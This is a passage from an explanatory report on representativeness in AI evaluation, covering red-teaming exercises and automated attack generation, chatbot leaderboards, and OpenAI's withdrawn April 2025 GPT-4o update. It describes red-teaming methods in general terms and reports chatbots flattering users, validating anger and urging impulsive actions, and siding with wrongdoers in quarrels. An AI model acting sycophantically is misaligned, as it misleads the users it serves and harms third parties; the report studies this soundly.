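Distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session. Participants also became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, but five of the 20 participants still reacted in ways that led them to recommend follow-up support. Fourteen participants still wanted more time, and some valued the chance to protect others like themselves.

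Anthropic's reviewers reported little distress, but they could skip conversations, and Anthropic had let its red teamers avoid upsetting topics. If STAR's results hold elsewhere, a developer could reduce the burden by having outsiders make the attacks and members of the group judge the replies. The members would still read the insults but would not spend 45 minutes eliciting them.

### Exercises across languages and countries

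Americans from many backgrounds may still miss harms that are obvious elsewhere. Most red-teaming research has focused on English, according to *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025). In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. Another 308 people took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how they tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and regional languages.

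The experts first chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their countries. The organisers started the discussion with categories from an American test, but the Indian experts put caste first and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese experts chose age, because prejudice there tends to favour older people over younger ones.

No national panel put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, but that does not mean such prejudice is rare or mild. The Indonesian experts themselves described hostile attitudes towards gay people. A small national panel that votes on priorities can overlook minorities within the country.

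The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would. When a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, it gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A participant flagged these as racial stereotypes, which someone unfamiliar with Singapore could easily have missed.

Human judges accepted 67 percent of the in-person flags in regional languages and 49 percent of those in English. These percentages measure how often a judge agreed with a red teamer, not how often a model failed. IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may be weaker outside English, but notes that the red teamers' own language skills could have affected the results. The gap could also come from differences between the judges, since IMDA's staff and associates scored the English replies and an annotator from each country scored those in its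 language. IMDA could have checked this by having the same bilingual judges score both sets.

Local knowledge did not settle every case. One participant objected when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. IMDA's report questions whether the model deserved a penalty, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports on a second exercise, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. This time the organisers chose to test whether applications leaked protected data. Participants succeeded by obtaining a specific piece of hidden text, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was offensive. This makes scoring more reliable but gives participants less opportunity to apply their own views of what is harmful.

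### Whose idea of harm an automated test uses

Developers increasingly use language models to write attacks and judge the results. Such systems can try far more prompts than people can, but a person still chooses the targets. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Features of the instructions, such as their length and how precisely they named a risk, predicted how often attacks succeeded.

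Some researchers also try to vary the attacker's identity. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of an invented expert or ordinary user. This raised the attack success rate by up to 144 percent over an existing automated method. In a 2026 follow-up, also called *PersonaTeaming*, human red teamers wrote the characters themselves. The resulting prompts surprised them, and even unrealistic ones gave them new ideas.

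An unrealistic character does little damage at this stage, because a person can check whether the failure it uncovers is real. It is a bigger problem when the character is also the judge. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) uses simulated judges from six broad regions, such as South Asia and Europe, to assess images for cultural harm, and describes them as an imperfect substitute for people from each culture. Six regions are also a coarse division, given how much priorities differed among the nine countries in Singapore's exercise. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models to rate text as a member of a group, the ratings often moved towards a stereotype of that group.

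Most automated judges come with no statement of whose point of view they represent. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave none, and many of the others took theirs from earlier work or left it to the judging software. A definition written for one product or country can therefore determine what counts as a failure in another.

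Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two Llama models, to eight automated judges. All eight agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that a human had labelled as successful attacks. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable, at 4.4 percent against 1.9 percent. Another rated the newer one as more vulnerable, at 7.7 percent against 3.5 percent. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

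Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb, and some came from different standards for harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two classed it as parody. Wan and colleagues recommend checking automated judges against a sample that people have labelled, and reporting what those people know about the subject. In their study, one researcher supplied all the human labels. They point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

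## Chatbot rankings from volunteers and from a census-weighted panel

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a free website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. It grew out of doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Nobody hires, screens or instructs the voters.

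*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the operators turn these votes into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a single score across all prompts. The formula can use shared opponents to compare two models that never met. The operators show closely matched models together more often because their order is harder to determine. Models whose margins of error overlap can share a rank.

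The scores follow the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. 凤凰网 reports that in the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503. A 24-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the time, excluding ties. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. Because the margins are so small, a modest change in who votes could reorder the list.

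### Who votes and what they ask

Little is known about the voters. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, and 77 percent of conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. LMArena later said its community included enthusiasts, students, developers and everyday users, but gave no proportions.

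The public voting log identifies voters only by a scrambled form of their network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from this log and found that the most active 1 percent of addresses cast 22 percent of them. An address only roughly corresponds to a person, since people in an office may share one and a traveller may use several.

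Evidence about the prompts is mixed. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest accounted for only about 1 percent. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that Arena's users lean towards software developers, who may submit too many puzzles and mathematics problems. They mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Beyond that anecdote, they found that about a fifth of the prompts Arena sent to their models between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025.

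The operators tested the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the same contests. The students, who spent three to five minutes checking facts in each, agreed with the voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters overlooking errors. The test supports the votes as a rough guide to accuracy but provides no evidence that voters share the public's tastes, because Berkeley graduate students aren't a representative sample of the public either.

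Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues looked only at fixed versions of models, which should have stayed the same. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent of votes. Votes from the same address became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. However, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change during 2024. A ranking built on choices between models can therefore stay stable as expectations rise, but a developer that tracks how often people reject its answers may wrongly conclude that its model has got worse.

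### Private tests and unequal access

Developers care about their rank because it affects publicity and product decisions. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer often ends up with several versions of a model that are similar in overall quality, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one it releases. LMArena tells visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

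Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image ranking. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. A developer could publish the best result and withhold the rest.

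To show how this helps, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied in *Our response* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. If it tested 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would on average be about 21 points too high by chance.

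That advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new visitors judge the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper reports the size inconsistently, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena also objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily.

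Choosing between versions that really differ has a more lasting effect. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps developers optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is a good argument if the voters' preferences resemble those of the people who will use the model. Otherwise, private testing lets an unrepresentative group change the product, even when no developer trains on its votes. Neither side has published a comparison of the chosen and rejected versions among ordinary users, so the size of this effect is unknown.

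Developers can also learn from Arena's prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Arena replies that open models accounted for 40.9 percent. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent. Including these brings their total for open models to 38.6 percent.

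To test whether Arena data help, they trained three versions of a small model from Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. The version trained without Arena conversations beat a Llama model 23.5 percent of the time on 500 prompts drawn from Arena. The version with 30 percent Arena data won 42.7 percent of the time, and the version with 70 percent won 49.9 percent. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena objects that GPT-4o judged these contests, so they do not measure success with human voters. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at answering what Arena's visitors ask without becoming more capable in general.

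Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab. Arena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026. Arena says any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It has promised to state that policy more clearly and to mark retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

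None of these changes affects who votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking formula can also adjust for the style of the answers. It can't adjust for voters' age or education unless Arena collects that information.

### The HUMAINE panel

Prolific, the platform Google's researchers used to recruit raters for DIVE, built a ranking called HUMAINE that records who is judging. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report that 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models.

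Prolific recruited them to fill 22 groups, or strata. Each country had three age groups and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. The strata overlapped, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belonged to three and could take part once for each.

Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to complete at least three turns, and the median conversation had six, whereas Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3. An AI model checked for careless messages, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6 percent of the sample. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

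Each participant then answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie:

- Which did the task and reasoned better?
- Which communicated better?
- Which adapted better as the conversation went on?
- Which was better on trust, ethics and safety?
- Which was better overall?

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated chatbots on 30 qualities. The researchers merged qualities that people barely distinguished.

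The main study produced 119,890 answers, or about 24,000 comparisons. That is roughly one comparison per person, so a few enthusiasts could not dominate the result as they might on Arena. The conversations also differed from Arena's. An AI model classified 71.5 percent of them as requests for information and only 2.4 percent as requests for technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, followed by sport.

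### From votes to a score for the population

HUMAINE's statistical model gives each chatbot a score for each question, much as Arena does for its single vote. It then raises or lowers each score according to the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, so a chatbot can score higher with people under 35 than with everyone else. The model uses the two chatbots' adjusted scores to predict the result of a comparison. A separate term for each question allows for ties, which are more common on some questions than others.

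The model keeps its adjustments for groups close to zero unless the data support larger ones. For example, it allows large adjustments for age if age groups differ consistently across many chatbots, but shrinks the adjustments for ethnicity if the differences between ethnic groups look random. This makes it less likely that a few unusual votes will be mistaken for a group's shared taste.

The final step is post-stratification, which weights each group by its share of the population. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census includes a question about party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

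To illustrate post-stratification, suppose a chatbot wins 60 percent of comparisons among young people, 50 percent among the middle-aged and 40 percent among older people. Suppose also that most visitors to the voting site are young, while the public is more evenly divided among the three age groups.

| Age group | Chatbot wins | Share of voters | Share of public | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
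| Young | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Middle | 50% | 25% | 33% | 1.32 |
| Old | 40% | 5% | 37% | 7.40 |

The two results are:

Voters: 0.70 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 40 = 56.5 percent

Public: 0.30 × 60 + 0.33 × 50 + 0.37 × 40 = 49.3 percent

The chatbot wins comfortably among voters but narrowly loses among the public. A site with data on its voters' ages could correct the result with the weights in the last column.

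Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, however. With 1,000 votes, only 50 come from older people, and each counts more than seven times. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 5.5, so the site could no longer tell whether the chatbot wins or loses with the public. Filling the groups in advance, as Prolific did, avoids this problem. If the site had recruited equal numbers from the three age groups, the margin would be about 3 points again.

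### Where age groups disagree

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Many lower-ranked models were too close to rank with confidence.

Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by calculating how far a model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those over 54. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

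Some changes in ranking are inevitable because closely matched models can swap places by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for why age stands out, because the sample was divided into only three age groups per country, so each had at least as many people as a typical ethnic or political group. It is less certain whether rankings differ more by politics or by ethnicity. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which covers the first edition with 27 models, described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political groups, while the later paper put the two in the opposite order.

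It is also unclear whether younger and older people want different things from the same answer or ask about different topics. Participants chose their own topics, so a model that is good at the topics young people raise would rank higher with them even if everyone had the same taste. Prolific listed the relationship between topics and demographic groups for further study.

How much the differences between groups matter depends on what the ranking is used for. Petrova and colleagues argue that a single list hides too much. According to the earlier account, though, group differences did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking. A company that wanted the most widely liked model could have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro in either case, but one building a product for retired people would have had good reason to avoid the Mistral model, despite its popularity with young people.

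Answers to the question about trust, ethics and safety were much less informative. Participants chose a tie 65 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent on the question about the overall winner. That leaves an average of about 22 decisive answers for each pair of models. xAI's Grok-3 led slightly on this question in the first edition, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in the later paper. The models may have been equally safe, but many conversations probably involved little that could prompt an unsafe answer, and someone comparing two recipes, for example, has little reason to trust one chatbot more than the other.

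In December 2025 a VentureBeat headline reported a trust score of 69 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 16 percent for Gemini 2.5. HUMAINE asks only which of two models is better, so a high score means that a model did well against the others in the ranking at the time, not that 69 percent of people trust it.

### What the weights leave uncorrected

HUMAINE's participants are still crowdworkers who signed up for paid online studies. Weighting by age corrects for how many older people are in the sample, but not for which older people join. In the invented example, suppose half of older people are comfortable with computers, and the chatbot wins 50 percent of the comparisons they judge and 30 percent of those the other half judge. Its win rate among all older people is 40 percent, as before. If nine in ten of the panel's older members are comfortable with computers, its win rate among them will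 be 48 percent. The weighted total is then 52.3 percent, so the chatbot appears to be the public's choice even though the public slightly prefers its rival.

To fix this, a researcher would have to record how comfortable people are with computers, know how common that comfort is in the population, and recruit enough people who lack it. HUMAINE did not stratify by gender, education or social class, and Petrova and colleagues list all three as possible additions.

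Weighting each characteristic separately can also miss the effects of combinations. In the model, being over 54 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative. Petrova and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on the rate of ties and found that combinations accounted for between 7 and 50 percent of the variation between groups. The largest figure was for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, but some of those groups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, provided only 26 observations. They left combinations out to keep the model simple and avoid fitting noise.

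The panel in the paper covered only the United States and the United Kingdom, two rich, mostly English-speaking countries. The newer product page for Prolific's *HUMAINE* mentions participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, though the core study still covers the same two countries. The ranking has also grown quickly. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that it contained 54 models by July 2026, including three that OpenAI had released the day before. Adding models this quickly is useful to buyers, but the people who respond within hours may be the panel's most frequent participants.

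Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if developers decide that volunteers' votes are inadequate. VentureBeat called HUMAINE "vendor-neutral", which is fair only in the sense that Prolific does not make the chatbots it ranks. Prolific has released the HUMAINE data, though, so others can check its conclusions and repeat the ranking with different weights.

The right weights also depend on whom the ranking is for. A census includes people who never use a chatbot. If the users of the invented chatbot were 55 percent young, 30 percent middle-aged and 15 percent old, it would win 54 percent of comparisons among them, which is closer to the volunteers' 56.5 percent than to the public's 49.3 percent. A developer that wants to predict which model its current customers will like should weight by its own customer records. Census weights make more sense for a government choosing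 a chatbot for a public service, or for a developer that wants to attract people who do not yet use one.

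## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, when users were the raters

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by adding a reward for the kind of answer users had rated well with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These users had asked the questions themselves, so no contractor had to guess what they meant. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

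### From the buttons to the withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second (2 May) describes the training and testing.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

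An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the older signals and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the older signals have the rest, the totals are:

Candid: (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.4 = 1.0 − 0.6w

Flattering: (1 − w) × 0.7 + w × 0.9 = 0.7 + 0.2w

The flattering answer wins only if w is above 0.375, so a weight of 0.25 looks safe. Another change might narrow the candid answer's lead on the older signals from 0.3 to 0.1. By itself, that change is also safe because the candid answer is still ahead. But it lowers the threshold for w to about 0.17, so the flattering answer wins at a weight of 0.25. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

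Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to choose between their impression and the test results, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

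Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. Four employees said that users who tried the new version were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The article and OpenAI's own account conflict on how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a more precise warning than the company has acknowledged.

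The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

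The late-March version that OpenAI had just restored also had the problem. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the late-March update was one of them.

### Approval in the moment and later interest

Suppose a user is furious with her sister and asks ChatGPT whether to send an angry message. One reply says her feelings are valid and offers a sharper draft. Another asks what the sister might have meant. The user can rate either reply within seconds, but she will not know for days or weeks which would have served her better, and by then she is unlikely to change her rating. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore trains the model on how users felt when they read the reply. Collecting ratings from every user would not solve this, because they would still come too early.

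Few users rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers using a coding assistant rated about 0.6 percent of its replies, and that 2 percent of their conversations contained a rating. The rate in ChatGPT may differ. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, the most common reason for not giving feedback was not knowing that the option existed, followed by a lack of time or interest. Users who give ratings select themselves, like the volunteers on ranking sites. An AI developer could correct for that by asking a random sample of users for ratings, but those users' first impressions would have the same limits as anyone else's.

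Anthropic's data provide some evidence that approval changes once people act on advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The model assessed each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

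The share fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had gone on to act against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. The method itself accounts for part of this drop, because the signs the classifier looked for often included regret. The researchers also had no ratings of alternative replies to the same messages, so they could not test whether users would have preferred more cautious answers.

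Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, with Claude's encouragement continued to rate their conversations more favourably than average. A developer that waited a month before asking for a rating would therefore miss some of the most serious failures. Later approval is better evidence of a person's interests than immediate approval, but the chatbot may have helped to form that later opinion.

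A reward model does not necessarily favour the answers that users like. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts, designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgment, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of such responses. This reward model would not have pushed Claude towards the problem as strongly as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might, but it would not have corrected it either.

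### The other person in the quarrel

The sister in the example cannot rate the reply, although it may determine whether she receives an apology. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattering advice affects people's willingness to make amends. The 2025 paper reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in 2026 under the same title adds a third.

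The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted verdict on every post was that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. The Decoder describes one writer who hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so OpenAI's model was already taking users' side too readily before the April update.

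In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the second, the researchers used the same replies but told some participants that a person had written them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

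Participants then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also rated the reply. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends | Quality of the reply | Would ask again |
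|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants who had received flattery were surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they thought the advice was better and trusted its source more. When they wrote to the other person, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received criticism. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Telling participants that an AI system had written the reply made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its influence.

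The preference for flattery was modest in the live chats. If ratings of quality were roughly normally distributed, the reported margin of error implies that a randomly chosen participant from the flattered group would rate the chatbot higher than a randomly chosen participant from the criticized group would about 59 percent of the time. But as the calculation for InstructGPT showed, training on a 59 percent preference can produce a model that gives nearly everyone the preferred answer.

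These experiments compared flattery with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. In the live chats, participants discussed their own conflicts, and nobody had judged who was at fault. The critical chatbot blamed everyone, including people who may have owed no apology. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had ruled on them, but those participants had no real relationship at stake.

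The researchers also measured intentions right after the exchange, among Americans recruited online. They did not follow up to see who apologized, or ask the other person in the quarrel what had happened. The experiments are good evidence that a single flattering exchange changes what people intend to do about a quarrel, but weaker evidence of how many relationships suffer.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it helped

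OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI also changed its training. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, it scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

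OpenAI designed both the reward and the test, so evidence from elsewhere is more persuasive. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o and disagreed with users more often. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back. The results were also unstable. When the auditors tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's service for developers in October, it showed the reverse of the behaviour they had found in August.

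OpenAI's training therefore seems to have reduced the problem without ending it. There is less evidence about the new release rules, because the test is whether OpenAI would hold back a model that users like. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon made it warmer. An announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's forum, said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, so OpenAI was by then running a check it had lacked in April. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users, and that the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent before the end of the year.

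OpenAI also brought in outside judges for conversations where a user's approval is an especially poor guide. According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with an October update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company reports that responses that fell short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common.

### How far the users were to blame

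The April update is evidence that training on users' approval makes a model flatter them, but it is not proof, although it is often cited as such. OpenAI's explanation supports the claim, and so do the employees who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal.

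*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models were not trained on ChatGPT users' thumbs ratings, so the result does not rule out the April reward signal as a cause of the sycophancy. But it makes it likely that the signal strengthened a habit GPT-4o already had, which would also explain why the earlier version excused the writer who left rubbish on a tree.

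Some forms of user judgment did work. Users made the public complaints that preceded the withdrawal, whereas the model had passed OpenAI's own test questions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some people caught ChatGPT flattering them. They asked the same question while pretending to be someone else, compared its replies with those of other chatbots, or noticed that it reversed its opinion when they rephrased a question. Comparing replies in these ways can reveal flattery that a user could not detect from one reply alone.

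A developer could ask users for that kind of judgment, for instance by showing them how the model answers both sides of the same quarrel. It could also ask them again after they have acted on the advice, which would help it find messages that users regret sending, but it still wouldn't hear from the people who received them, such as the sister.

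## Robots and other aids tested on people other than their users

ChatGPT's users could at least rate the replies they received, but someone who needs a robot's help to eat or open a door may never try one while its designers can still change it. Researchers often test these robots on students instead, much as AI developers ask crowdworkers to stand in for a chatbot's users.

### Who takes part in robot studies

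*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 749 papers, covering 827 studies, from the main conference on human–robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. It examined whether the participants were "WEIRD", a 2010 acronym for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Psychologists had based many findings on such people, often undergraduates, and treated the results as true of everyone.

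Only 259 studies stated where they took place, and some named more than one country. Of the 272 locations, about 75 percent were Western, including 112 in the United States. Under 10 percent of studies gave participants' nationality, and 68 of them gave exact numbers, covering 9,977 people. For each country, the reviewers calculated a representation ratio:

ratio = share of participants / share of world population

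A ratio of 1 means that a country's share of the participants equals its share of the world's population. The ratio is 0.1 for India and about 15 for the United States, which supplied 6,363 of the 9,977 participants (63.8 percent) but has about 4.3 percent of the world's people.

These ratios are rough. The 68 studies had an average of 147 participants each, but the median study in the review had 17 men and 15 women, so a few unusually large studies may account for much of the American majority. Ireland's ratio is about 34, more than twice that of the United States, but it is based on 213 people.

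Participants were also well educated and fairly young. Of the 270 studies that clearly reported education, 239 included highly educated people and 21 included people with no more than lower secondary schooling. The average age was 24 or below in about a third of the 391 studies that reported it.

Only 150 studies reported anything about disability. Thirteen openly excluded people with certain disabilities, but 69 probably excluded some through unstated assumptions. For example, asking people to judge a robot from a video assumes that they can see, and asking them to walk with a robot assumes that they can walk. Another 18 studies described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing, and 12 of these aimed to develop technology for disabled people.

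The review measures who took part and what the papers reported. Seaborn and colleagues left to later work the question of whether other participants would have produced different results. They also warn that missing details do not prove exclusion, since more than half of the papers were at most four pages long and had little room to describe participants. In each of two earlier experiments, disabled and non-disabled people tried the same assistive robot, which provides some evidence on whether results depend on who takes part.

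### A feeding robot tried by students and by people who need help eating

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot that scoops food from a bowl and places it in a person's mouth. The person controls the robot with buttons on a screen. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested it on nine able-bodied students, eight of them men, and later on eight people whose motor impairments made it hard to eat with ordinary utensils.

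On a scale from 1 to 5, the students gave ease of use an average rating of 4.00, and the people with motor impairments gave it 4.75. Their average ratings for safety were 4.22 and 4.50. The two groups did not differ significantly in ease, comfort, safety or success.

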